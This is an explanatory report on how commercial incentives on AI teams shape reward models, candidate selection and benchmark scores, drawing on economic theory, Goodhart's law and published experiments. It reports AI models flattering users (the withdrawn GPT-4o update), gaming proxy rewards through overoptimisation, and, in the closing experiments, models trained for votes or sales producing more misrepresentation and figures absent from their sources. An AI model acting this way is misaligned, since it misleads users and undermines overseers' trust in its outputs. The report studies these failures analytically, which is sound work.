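# How incentives on AI teams shape reward models and evaluation metrics

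## Who decides what an AI model is rewarded for

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, runs on such models. Companies build them in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents, which gives it knowledge and fluency but does not make it an assistant. During post-training, the company shows it good answers, scores the answers it writes, and adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more common. A reward signal is any number used in post-training to rate one response above another.

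Developers have no formula for a good answer, so they rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about. Examples include a rater's preference between two answers and the share of users who click a thumbs-up. The people who choose these proxies have product targets, deadlines, competitors and careers to think about. A manager who needs more customers to come back next month may favor a signal that tracks whether customers liked the last answer, and that preference could change what the model learns. It is hard to establish how often this happens or how much it matters, because an innocent mistake in choosing a proxy can produce the same model.

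### From example answers to published scores

OpenAI describes post-training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which it wrote after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The process begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses written by humans or existing models. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) contrasts this imitation with the reinforcement learning that follows, which optimises the model's own outputs against an explicit reward.

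Much of an AI model's reward comes from comparisons. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Sometimes another AI model does this, following criteria that researchers wrote. People cannot compare every answer a model will write during training, so researchers train a reward model, a separate model that predicts how good a rater would find a response. In the standard design, the difference between two responses' scores determines the predicted probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. The probability is 50 per cent if the scores are equal, about 73 per cent if they differ by 1, and about 88 per cent if they differ by 2. The reward model learns whatever raters reliably favour, so if they favour long answers, it gives longer answers higher scores.

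During reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with reward signals, and updates the model to make the higher-rated responses more likely. The signals are weighted, and they cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and to users' liking, and whether it fits the Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) explains that training also keeps the model close to its starting point, so that its language does not drift as it learns to earn more reward. The paper adds that the reward typically arrives once for a whole answer or turn, while training adjusts the probabilities of individual fragments of text, so a phrase that happened to be in a high-scoring answer can become more likely along with the rest of it.

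What comes out is a candidate model. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them into one candidate, which, as the process stood in spring 2025, went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations run the candidate on prepared datasets in maths, coding, chat and personality.
- Experienced staff talk to it and form an impression, which they informally call a "vibe check".
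- Safety evaluations test whether it meets a bar that can block the launch.
- An A/B test gives it to a small number of users and compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, their choices between answers side by side, and their patterns of use.

Someone then decides whether to launch the model. When companies release a major model, they usually publish its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they choose which scores to include.

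### The people at each step

| Step | Who mostly decides | What tends to count as success for them |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers and comparisons | Researchers write the instructions; contractors write and rate answers | Papers and better models for researchers; pay per task or per hour for contractors |
| Reward models and weights | Post-training researchers, including the model-behaviour team | Evaluation results, papers, improvements that reach the product |
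| Choice among candidates | Product managers, with researchers and data scientists | Retention, user ratings, speed, cost |
| Launch | Executives and product leaders, with safety staff | Release dates, revenue, avoiding a public failure |
| Published scores | Researchers and executives | Papers, standing against competitors |

The right-hand column is partly inference, because companies seldom publish how they appraise staff. Job advertisements list duties rather than appraisal criteria, but they do show who is responsible for which metrics. In its advertisement for a *Researcher, Agent Post-Training, Personality*, OpenAI says the researcher will improve reward models, collect preference data with human trainers, and study which behaviours create "trust, satisfaction, continued use, and successful outcomes". Continued use is only one item on that list, and the company also wants agents that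 handle disagreement honestly. Contractors face a simpler pressure. When they are paid per task, a rater who checks every claim in a long answer earns less per hour than one who judges the answer by its appearance.

Researchers who publish also have an audience outside the company. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of people who worked on text-generating systems before the chatbot boom. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent evaluated mainly to have results for academic papers. Most of them were academics, so the figure is a poor guide to a company's product team.

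OpenAI's model-behaviour team decides what personality the model should have. In August 2025 OpenAI told staff that this group of roughly 14 researchers would join the larger post-training group and report to its head, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI merges Model Behavior team into Post Training* (2025), which relays reporting by TechCrunch. In a more recent job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, OpenAI still places the team in post-training and seeks someone "passionate about product-driven research". This arrangement puts people with taste in model behaviour close to the reward signals, but it also gives them the same boss as the people whose work they might object to.

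A wider group of people helps write down how the model should behave. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a cross-departmental group approves the final version, according to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The Model Spec commits OpenAI to optimising responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. But it describes the behaviour OpenAI wants without saying how to train for it, so the commitment constrains whoever sets the reward weights only as far as colleagues hold them to it.

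Product managers connect users' behaviour to training. OpenAI's *Product Manager, Core Models* describes a manager who turns product usage and feedback into "training priorities, and launch decisions" and defines success across offline evaluations and product metrics. OpenAI wants this person to distinguish useful metrics from convenient ones, which suggests that the company knows the risk of relying on convenient metrics. A neighbouring team, described in OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Model Flywheel*, builds the measurement systems that run from user signals to launch scorecards.

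OpenAI also assigns responsibility for retention. Its *Product Manager, ChatGPT Growth* advertisement sought someone to lead retention efforts, with a strong record of improving engagement or retention. Public advertisements rarely reveal more than this about how an employee will be appraised. However, the manager works on onboarding and product features and has no stated say over reward signals. Nor does the team in OpenAI's *Growth* advertisement, which "drives user and revenue growth". Growth targets could therefore affect the model only through the people who choose training priorities and candidate models. Those people do see related numbers. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) rejects time spent as a measure of success but says the company tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly.

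Records are better for executives, because listed companies and those about to list must disclose a good deal. Microsoft's list of chief executive Satya Nadella's achievements in 2025, reprinted in Windows Central's report on his pay, included revenue growth of 15 per cent and more than 100 million monthly users of the company's Copilot apps. His pay slipped to $90.6 million a year later on weaker revenue from Xbox games (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, earned $18 million in 2025, mostly in stock (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing shows CEO Dario Amodei earned $18M last year*). Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), but Anthropic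 blacked out the targets.

Some counterweights to financial pressure exist. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against a public benefit purpose, and a trust whose members have no financial stake and can elect a majority of the board. OpenAI's safety team now sits inside the research organisation. According to The Next Web, the company says this lets safety staff influence a model from the start instead of checking it at the end, while critics say it makes the team less independent of research. All this shows that the people at the top face financial pressure, but not that an executive has ever changed a reward weight.

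### Three routes from an incentive to the model

An incentive can reach the model through the weights on reward signals, through the choice among finished candidates, or through what nobody measures.

Suppose a user makes a factual mistake and the model can answer in two ways. Two reward signals score each answer from 0 to 1, one for accuracy and one for user approval. Training multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

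| | Accuracy | Approval | Total at 0.8/0.2 | Total at 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer that corrects the mistake | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Answer that plays the mistake down | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, training favours the correction. With equal weights it favours the softer answer, even though the scores are the same. The ranking flips when the weight on accuracy falls below 0.625. Rescaling the scores can also flip it. If someone triples the approval scores and keeps the original weights, the softer answer's weighted lead on approval becomes 0.30, which is larger than the correction's weighted lead of 0.24 on accuracy. So a team can change a model's behaviour by adding or rescaling a signal, without deciding that approval matters more than accuracy.

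Choosing which candidate model to launch can make a model more flattering even when the reward signals are sound and none of them rewards flattery. Suppose ten candidates differ at random in helpfulness and flattery, the two traits are independent and vary equally, and users in an A/B test like both equally well. If the company launches the winner, that model will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations above the typical candidate in both helpfulness and flattery. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. If each round in such a series starts from the previous winner, small changes can add up.

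If nobody measures a quality, the model isn't rewarded for it and it doesn't affect the decision to launch. The model can lose some of that quality in exchange for gains elsewhere, and every score will improve. For example, a flattering GPT-4o update passed a launch process that had no test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Measuring a quality helps little if no decision depends on the result. In early 2025, OpenAI evaluated hallucination and deception but used the results more to track overall progress than to block launches. Incentives affect what gets measured because tests take staff time, and a team with a release date gains little by building one that its own model might fail.

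### Telling distortion from error

Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both predict this kind of trouble. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities use it for control. His law is now usually stated more broadly, as the claim that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes a target. In the same decade, the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was supposed to monitor. A standard example is that teachers whose jobs depend on test scores may teach to the test.

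Unlike Campbell's law, which concerns people with something to gain, Goodhart's law needs only an optimiser. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes reward overoptimisation, in which a model's proxy scores keep rising during training while the real quality of its responses stalls or falls. This can happen even in a laboratory whose staff have no stake in the outcome, so a model that games its reward is, on its own, weak evidence that anyone's incentives were bad.

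When a reward signal turns out to be wrong, there are three possible explanations: someone chose or kept it because it helped them meet a target, someone made an honest mistake, or no better measure was practical. OpenAI's list of reasons why its models depart from the Model Spec includes training that lags behind the document, training that accidentally teaches the wrong thing, situations that training never covered, and lessons that generalise in unintended ways. Incentives are not on the list, but a company explaining its own failures might be expected to leave them out.

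OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best documented case of an honest mistake in setting rewards. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models began to put goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after that model's launch. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". Staff found that the reward signal for this personality scored answers with creature words above answers without them in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. The habit then spread to ordinary conversations, probably in part because the company reused the model's own outputs as training examples. This is the company's account of itself, but the case looks like an error because no one plausibly benefited from it and OpenAI removed the signal soon after finding the cause.

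When the team behind Google's NotebookLM wanted to know whether its AI-generated podcasts were entertaining, yes-or-no ratings and rating scales both proved inadequate because humour depends so heavily on context. Van der Maden and colleagues, who cite this example, separate four decisions that people tend to conflate: what quality to assess, how to observe it, which number to compute, and what value counts as good enough. The last decision reveals the most about incentives. The lack of a good instrument can explain why a team fails to measure helpfulness, but not why it lowers the pass mark in the week before a release without having learned anything new about where the mark should be.

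The direction of errors gives some evidence of whether incentives or honest mistakes caused them. Honest mistakes should sometimes help the company and sometimes hurt it, while incentives should produce errors that help it. But raters who enjoy agreement would also bias a model in one direction, even at a university with nothing to sell. A stronger test changes the incentive and keeps the measurement problem the same, for instance by paying some teams for retention and others for accuracy and checking whether they pick different signals for the same task. If outsiders with no stake in the result choose the same flawed metric, the difficulty of measurement is the more likely cause. Internal records provide the most direct evidence of motive, since they can show whether anyone proposed a better measure, what it would have cost, and who turned it down.

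Flattery is a hard case for all of these tests. Users' clicks are a flawed signal because they sometimes favour agreeable answers, but they also appeal to a company because they may indicate which customers will stay. A company can adopt such a signal in good faith and then have little reason to look for its flaws.

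## What economic theory predicts when a proxy is rewarded

Long before chatbots existed, economists and management scholars studied organisations that reward a proxy for what they want. Their theories predict when rewarding a proxy will do harm, roughly how much, and when it is still worthwhile. These theories describe people and firms, but some of the maths also applies to language models, because training pushes a model towards a high reward much as a bonus pushes an employee towards a high score.

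*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, gave the problem its best-known name. Kerr observes that people find out what an organisation rewards and then do it, or pretend to, often neglecting everything else. In one of his cases, an insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, but those who received too much mostly kept quiet, so even an accurate count missed most overpayments. New staff soon learned an informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!" A chatbot company whose users complain about blunt answers but never about flattering ones would have the same problem.

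His table of common follies includes companies that hope for candour but reward agreement with the boss, or hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, even with defects. He also notes that the staff who introduce a new programme would usually have to evaluate it too, and that they tend to collect success stories instead.

Kerr suggests four causes: managers like simple numbers, they reward what is easy to see, they put fairness ahead of efficiency, and sometimes they are hypocrites who are getting what they want. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, offer a kinder reading. Organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals, and in their view a mismatch between rewards and stated hopes can be a sensible way to serve both. A company that rewards growth while asking for accuracy might therefore be confused, insincere or balancing two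 real needs. Kerr's cases don't show which explanation is right, and because he picked them for having gone wrong, they can't be used to estimate how common the folly is.

### When tasks compete for attention

Economists treat rewarding a proxy as a principal-agent problem. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) sets out the classic version, in which an agent's action produces output that a principal owns. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the agent several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. A bonus then makes the agent work harder and also changes what the agent works on.

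Their running example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills fairly well and curiosity or creative thinking badly. Suppose the employer can measure the first task with some noise and can't measure the second at all. If the best arrangement involves some of both, the best bonus on the measured task is

bonus = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

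B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks is worth to the employer. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ describes how quickly one task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of the other. The denominator lowers the bonus when the measure is noisy (σ²) and the agent dislikes risky pay (r).

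The numerator matters most here. If the measure has no noise and B₁, B₂, C₁₁ and C₂₂ all equal 1, the best bonus is 1 when the tasks don't affect each other. It falls to 0.5 when they compete (C₁₂ = 0.5), because the bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task. It rises to 1.5 when doing one makes the other easier (C₁₂ = −0.5). Rewarding a proxy can therefore improve work that nobody measures. An engineer who gets a bonus for factual accuracy may build a source-checking tool that also makes it easier to catch answers that are accurate but misleading.

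Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best when the work is worthless without an unmeasured task and that task draws on the same pool of attention as the measured one. Any bonus on the measured task would lead the agent to give it all of that attention. The result holds even if the agent doesn't mind risk, but it assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. Many earlier models did not make this assumption.

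Some facts about firms fit this theory. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales, so their income depended heavily on results, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom attribute the difference to ownership. A franchisee who lets a restaurant run down bears the loss in its value, while a salaried manager with a large sales bonus would not. In the electronics industry, difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own sales staff. Both patterns may have other explanations, but both suggest that employers often choose not to tie pay to measures they have.

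The model implies that an AI researcher who divides the week between raising an evaluation score and looking for faults that no evaluation covers should not get a large bonus for the score. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first, which suggests splitting the researcher's job between two people.

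### A bonus on a distorted metric

A bonus based on a single metric with no noise can still misdirect effort if the metric rewards the wrong actions. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, distinguishes two properties of performance measures, risk and distortion. Risk is the random variation in the measure. Distortion is the extent to which the measure rewards a different mix of actions from the one the employer values.

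Suppose a team can put effort into accuracy, a₁, and into flattery, a₂. Each unit of accuracy adds 1 to the product's true value and each unit of flattery subtracts 0.5, so the value vector is f = (1, −0.5). Each unit of either raises users' approval by 1, so the metric vector is g = (1, 1). Effort costs the team ½(a₁² + a₂²), and the company pays a bonus of b for each point of approval.

1. The next unit of effort in either direction earns b and costs as much as the effort already made in that direction. The team therefore stops at a₁ = b and a₂ = b.
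2. The true value produced is b − 0.5b = 0.5b.
3. The effort costs ½(b² + b²) = b².
4. The net gain is 0.5b − b². It peaks where 0.5 − 2b = 0, so the best bonus is 0.25 and the gain is 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625.
5. If the company could direct effort itself, it would choose a = (1, −0.5), where negative effort on flattery means work spent removing it. That produces a value of 1.25 at a cost of 0.625, a net gain of 0.625.

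| Bonus | Approval score | True value | Cost of effort | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |

So the best possible bonus captures a tenth of the attainable gain, and a bonus of 1 is worse than no bonus. That fraction is the square of the cosine of the angle between f and g, here 0.5² / (1.25 × 2) = 0.1. Baker uses the cosine to measure how well a metric lines up with value. If the company could measure accuracy alone, the best bonus would be 1 and the net gain 0.5, which is 80 per cent of what is attainable, compared with 10 per cent under the original metric.

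True value rises with the bonus throughout the table, so users are better off with the large bonus than with none. The large bonus is still a bad deal because half the effort goes into flattery, and somebody has to pay for that effort. The bonus makes the product worse only if flattery does more harm than accuracy does good. If each unit of flattery subtracted 1.5 from true value, every extra unit of bonus would lower true value by 0.5, and the company should pay no bonus.

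The algebra used for staff also describes a model in training if we replace the cost of effort with the penalty that keeps the model near its starting point, and let b be the strength of the reward. But that penalty isn't an expense like staff time, so with the original numbers, stronger training on approval would keep improving the model, though far less than a better signal would. The simple theory therefore predicts wasted effort more readily than damage.

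The example assumes that every relationship is linear, that the two kinds of effort don't interfere with each other, and that the team cares only about the bonus and the cost of effort. It also lets the team reduce flattery below its starting level. If flattery were already at zero and could only go up, the attainable gain would be 0.5 and the best bonus would produce an eighth of it. Noise makes the bonus even less useful. The best rate becomes 0.5/(2 + rσ²), so if rσ² is 2, the best rate falls by half to 0.125, and the net gain also halves.

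Firms seem to pay attention to these properties. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined the contracts of car-dealership managers, using indicators of risk, distortion and possible manipulation. The firms appeared to choose the best available measure on these criteria and attach the main bonus to it. Chatbot makers lack the decades of experience that car dealers have had in learning which measures are misleading.

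### Picking the highest score

Even if a company rewards nobody for a high score, the score can mislead when the company tests several candidate models and keeps the winner. Suppose N models are equally good, and each one's score is its true quality plus normally distributed noise. The winner is then the model with the most favorable noise, and we can calculate how much its score overstates its quality on average.

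The chance that all N scores fall below some level is the chance that one score does, raised to the power N. If each of ten candidates has a 93.3 per cent chance of scoring below a level, the winner has an even chance of doing so, because 0.933 to the tenth power is about 0.5. On a normal curve, that level is 1.50 standard deviations above the mean, and it is the winner's median score. The winner's average score is slightly higher, at 1.54, because very lucky scores raise the average. Meta privately tested 27 variants on one leaderboard, a public ranking of models, before a release. For 27 candidates, the winner's median is 1.95 and the average is 2.00.

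The size of the overstatement in points depends on the test. If a model gets 80 per cent of answers right, its score on a random set of 1,000 questions will have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. The best score among ten equally good models would then overstate that model's ability by about 1.9 points, and the best among 27 by about 2.5. In practice the overstatement is usually smaller, because similar models tend to get the same questions right.

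If the candidates do differ in quality, picking the one with the highest score helps. If quality and noise vary equally, the best of ten will have a true quality about 1.1 standard deviations above average, as in the earlier A/B test example. Its score will be about 2.2 above, and half of that will be luck. With 27 candidates, the gain in true quality rises to 1.4. Testing more candidates gives a company both a better model and a more exaggerated score, so testing many is, on its own, weak evidence that the company acted badly.

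Decision theorists call this exaggeration the optimizer's curse. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) combines it with Goodhart's law under the name "Goodhart's curse", and argues that even weak optimisation for a measure makes missing the target more likely. The exaggeration alone is easy to correct, because scoring the winner again on fresh questions brings its expected score down to its true quality. But a team that wants an impressive number has no reason to retest.

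### Four ways to lose the link

Selection luck is the simplest of the four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). The examples in the last column are illustrations.

| Type | Mechanism | On an AI team |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a noisy score also selects for the noise | The winning candidate got lucky in its test |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds | Raters liked fuller answers, and training makes answers far longer than any they rated |
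| Causal | An intervention raises the metric without raising the goal | A designer enlarges the thumbs-up button |
| Adversarial | Somebody with other goals exploits the metric | Paid raters learn which answers pass quality checks and choose those |

Manheim and Garrabrant write the regressional case as metric = goal + noise and call it unavoidable. *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it looks like the easiest case to beat, because one can "just use Bayes!" Both are right, because Bayes' rule can correct the team's expectations and still leave the same lucky candidate in first place. If quality and noise vary equally, the rule halves the winner's estimated lead, but when every candidate is equally noisy, the ranking doesn't change.

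In the extremal type, the linear relationships in the bonus example no longer hold. A reward model learns from answers like those raters have seen, but training then searches for answers with unusually high scores, which may be quite different. *Embedded Agency* describes this type as harder to anticipate than the regressional one because behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the learned relationship is an approximation that becomes inaccurate at extreme values. In the other, the relationship itself changes, as when wind becomes stronger than an instrument was built to record.

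El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm from strong optimisation depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, in other words on how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful. Intuitively, the weak version arises because, when extreme errors are more common than extremely good answers, a very high score is more likely to come from an error. Past some point, a harder search then finds only bigger errors. A team can't easily check the tails for its own reward model, because extreme cases are rare in its data.

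The causal type can happen in several ways. For example, teaching pupils general test-taking skills raises their scores on two different exams and weakens the relationship between those scores. If a teacher instead alters the grades directly, this breaks the link between grades and learning.

Only the adversarial type requires people whose goals differ from the company's. Manheim and Garrabrant link one version of it to Campbell's law and another to the "cobra effect", named after a possibly legendary bounty in colonial India that led people to breed cobras for the reward. Incentives still affect the other three types, because they influence how hard a team optimises, how many candidates it tries and whether it checks for problems afterwards.

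### Who pays for a good benchmark

So far the company has chosen its own measure. But rival companies, customers and regulators all use the same benchmarks, and no single user has reason to pay what a good one is worth. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) treats a published score as the sum of an AI model's true quality, a systematic bias and random error, which shrinks as the benchmark's validity grows. Validity depends on how well each question distinguishes between models. A question does this best when its difficulty is close to what the best models can manage, and less well if developers have seen it or trained for it. As models improve, old questions stop distinguishing between them, and someone has to write harder ones at a rising cost.

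A benchmark's maker pays the full cost of making it but keeps only a fraction of the benefit. Esposito and Zhang show that, under standard assumptions, the maker will invest too little. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a benchmark's value grows with the square root of spending on it. A maker who captures 30 per cent of the value would then spend 9 per cent of the ideal amount. Esposito and Zhang list the actual size of the captured fraction as an open question.

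The second result concerns companies that can influence what a benchmark covers. Such a company spends effort shifting the benchmark's weights towards things its models do well, and it gains more from this when the score matters more and when the designers are easier to influence. It can do this without falsifying results, by choosing which skills to include, which failures to leave out and when to retire a question its models do badly on. The economic model, which has no term for designers who refuse, thus predicts too few demanding independent benchmarks and too many that favour whoever paid for them.

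Esposito and Zhang support the claim that good questions are expensive with pay data on more than 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance who did AI training and evaluation work. The work paid a premium over their main jobs, and this premium was about 28 percentage points higher for people on the hardest quarter of tasks than for people on the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. The data come from micro1, a company that recruits these professionals for AI developers. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government's staff profile *Professor Mark Esposito* lists Esposito as the company's chief economist. Because micro1 supplies scarce experts, it benefits from the conclusion that AI evaluation needs them, so data from other sources would be welcome.

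The wage figures support only one step in the argument, that clients pay more for difficult work. They don't show that the market produces too few valid benchmarks. The economic model also assumes that harder questions need better experts. Questions that people find easy but AI models still get wrong would weaken that assumption, because ordinary people could write them.

### A simulated market for scores

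It is hard to study how everyone in such a market reacts to everyone else, because no one can rerun the AI industry with different benchmarks. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford University, instead simulates the industry with six kinds of actor: model providers, evaluators, consumers, regulators, funders and the media. Language models play the strategy teams of six providers, the regulator and the funders, while fixed rules govern the media and 51 groups of consumers. Each run lasts 40 rounds, each representing a month.

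Every provider has a level of ability in reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and agentic work, meaning tasks a model carries out on its own over many steps. A benchmark gives these six abilities hidden weights. In each round the simulation draws a noisy score for each provider and publishes the provider's highest score so far, so repeated testing can raise the published score through luck. Providers compare their scores with what they expected, update their guesses about the weights, and decide where to invest. Consumers choose a provider partly on published scores, but their satisfaction depends on the provider's true abilities and on what they need.

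The simulation's main measure is the score-satisfaction gap, which is a benchmark's published score minus the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs most resemble what it tests. The gap can open without any provider setting out to cheat, because the benchmarks put more weight on reasoning and coding than consumers do, and because providers find that investing for benchmarks raises scores faster than investing for consumers does. But Dave and colleagues built the first condition into the simulation, and they acknowledge that its structure partly defines the gap. The simulation shows that the explanation is internally consistent, but it is not evidence that real providers behave this way.

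The simulation also tested a popular remedy, the holdout, which is a set of test items withheld from developers so they can't train or tune on them. Moving from fully public to fully private benchmarks shrank the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three: instruction following, clinical reasoning and legal reasoning. When simple rules replaced the language models as planners, the gap shrank on nine.

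The clinical reasoning benchmark shows why. It mostly tests knowledge, which has a weight of 0.65, but the simulated providers had invested more in reasoning because the full set of benchmarks rewarded it. The private version moved a little of the weight from knowledge to reasoning, so scores rose even though consumers who needed medical knowledge were no better served.

The simulation supports only a narrow version of the claim that private tests can backfire, because it models going private mainly as a change in a benchmark's weights. That one change represents memorised questions, training aimed at the test, and deliberately tricky private items all at once. When Dave and colleagues kept the weights the same and changed only the reporting, each benchmark's gap widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, with no stable pattern. So the lesson for an evaluator is to check that the hidden questions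 measure the same thing as the public ones.

Language-model planners and rule-based planners agreed on the direction of the change for 12 of 13 benchmarks. Rescoring the providers' final abilities under both sets of weights gave the right direction for all 13, while rescoring their starting abilities got three wrong, so the investments made during a run matter. These checks all compare the simulation with itself. Dave and colleagues used their own judgment to set consumers' needs, and measuring the gap only against consumers who care most about safety reverses the result for four of the 13 benchmarks. They describe their findings as hypotheses for others to test on real leaderboards.

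### Norms, reputation and returning customers

The theories above mostly assume that people care only about pay and effort, and this is their weakest point. Kerr concedes that some employees care about doing their job well whatever the reward, though he adds that the employer is then just a "fortunate bystander".

Norms can be worth a lot. Suppose the team in the bonus example would put 0.5 units of effort into accuracy unpaid, out of professional pride, and only departures from that level are a burden to it. With no bonus, the company gains 0.5, eight times what it gained from an indifferent team with the best bonus. The best bonus is still 0.25 and still adds only 0.0625. A bonus of 1 reduces the company's total gain to zero.

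A company can therefore reduce the harm from distorted metrics through its choice of whom to hire. Chaigneau (2026) shows in a formal model that firms do best with managers whose own preferences lean towards whatever the firm measures badly. The firm can then offer strong incentives for what it measures well and rely on the manager's convictions to protect the rest. An AI company might give growth targets to product leads who strongly dislike flattery from models. This works only while those leads have the authority to act on their convictions and remember what the metric stands for. Experiments on surrogation, people's tendency to treat a metric as if it were the goal, give some reason to doubt that they will remember.

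Managers can also use judgment instead of a formula, and reward good work that no metric measures. But an employer who decides after the fact can save money by claiming that the work was poor. Baldenius and Glover (2010) compare two remedies: a bonus pool, and the reputation that an employer builds through repeated dealings with the same staff. Repeated dealings help keep the employer honest, but they also give employees who share a bonus pool more opportunity to collude.

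The risk of losing repeat customers similarly discourages shortcuts, if customers can tell when the product has got worse. If a subscriber brings in a profit of $10 a month and has a 95 per cent chance of staying from each month to the next, the expected future profit is $190. A shortcut might earn an extra $5 now but carry a 20 per cent chance that the subscriber notices and leaves, which reduces expected future profit by $38. If that chance is only 1 per cent, the expected loss is $1.90 and the shortcut is profitable.

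Code that crashes is close to the first case, and flattery is close to the second. Dave and colleagues similarly describe model capabilities as something consumers can't directly assess, which is why consumers rely on scores. Reputation should therefore protect users better against crashing code than against flattery, where they need more protection. It could even harm users if the customers who enjoy flattery are the ones who stay.

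Baker wrote in the American Economic Review that agency theory's ability to predict which employees get incentive pay "has not been very impressive". Some employees work under strong explicit incentives and others under none, in ways the standard models did not predict. Multitask models were developed partly to address this, and they do explain why so many employers pay a flat salary. They are better at predicting the direction of a bonus's effect on behavior than its size.

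## Experiments that train models for approval, engagement or sales

Researchers measure how far a distorted reward can change a model by training it on an objective that a commercial team might want, such as sales or thumbs-up clicks, and comparing the result with the original model. Because the researchers choose the objective, these experiments can show how it changes a model, but not why a company would choose it.

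### Sales, votes and likes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini voted for one of them as each of 20 characters. In one version of the training, the model learned to imitate the winning message. In another, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the characters thought of both messages. El and Zou instructed the model throughout to stay faithful to its source.

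El and Zou then pitted each trained model against its untrained self on new items, and used GPT-4o to look for problems in the messages. These are the main results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | Votes won against untrained model | Problem checked | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
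| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Figures not in the source | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Figures not in the source | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Figures not in the source | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Figures not in the source | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The clearest case is Qwen's social media posts, where the share with unsupported figures nearly tripled after training. Three runs of the check gave similar results. In one post, the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the article reported at least 78. El and Zou call this disinformation, but their check counts any number that is missing from the source, including harmless ones.

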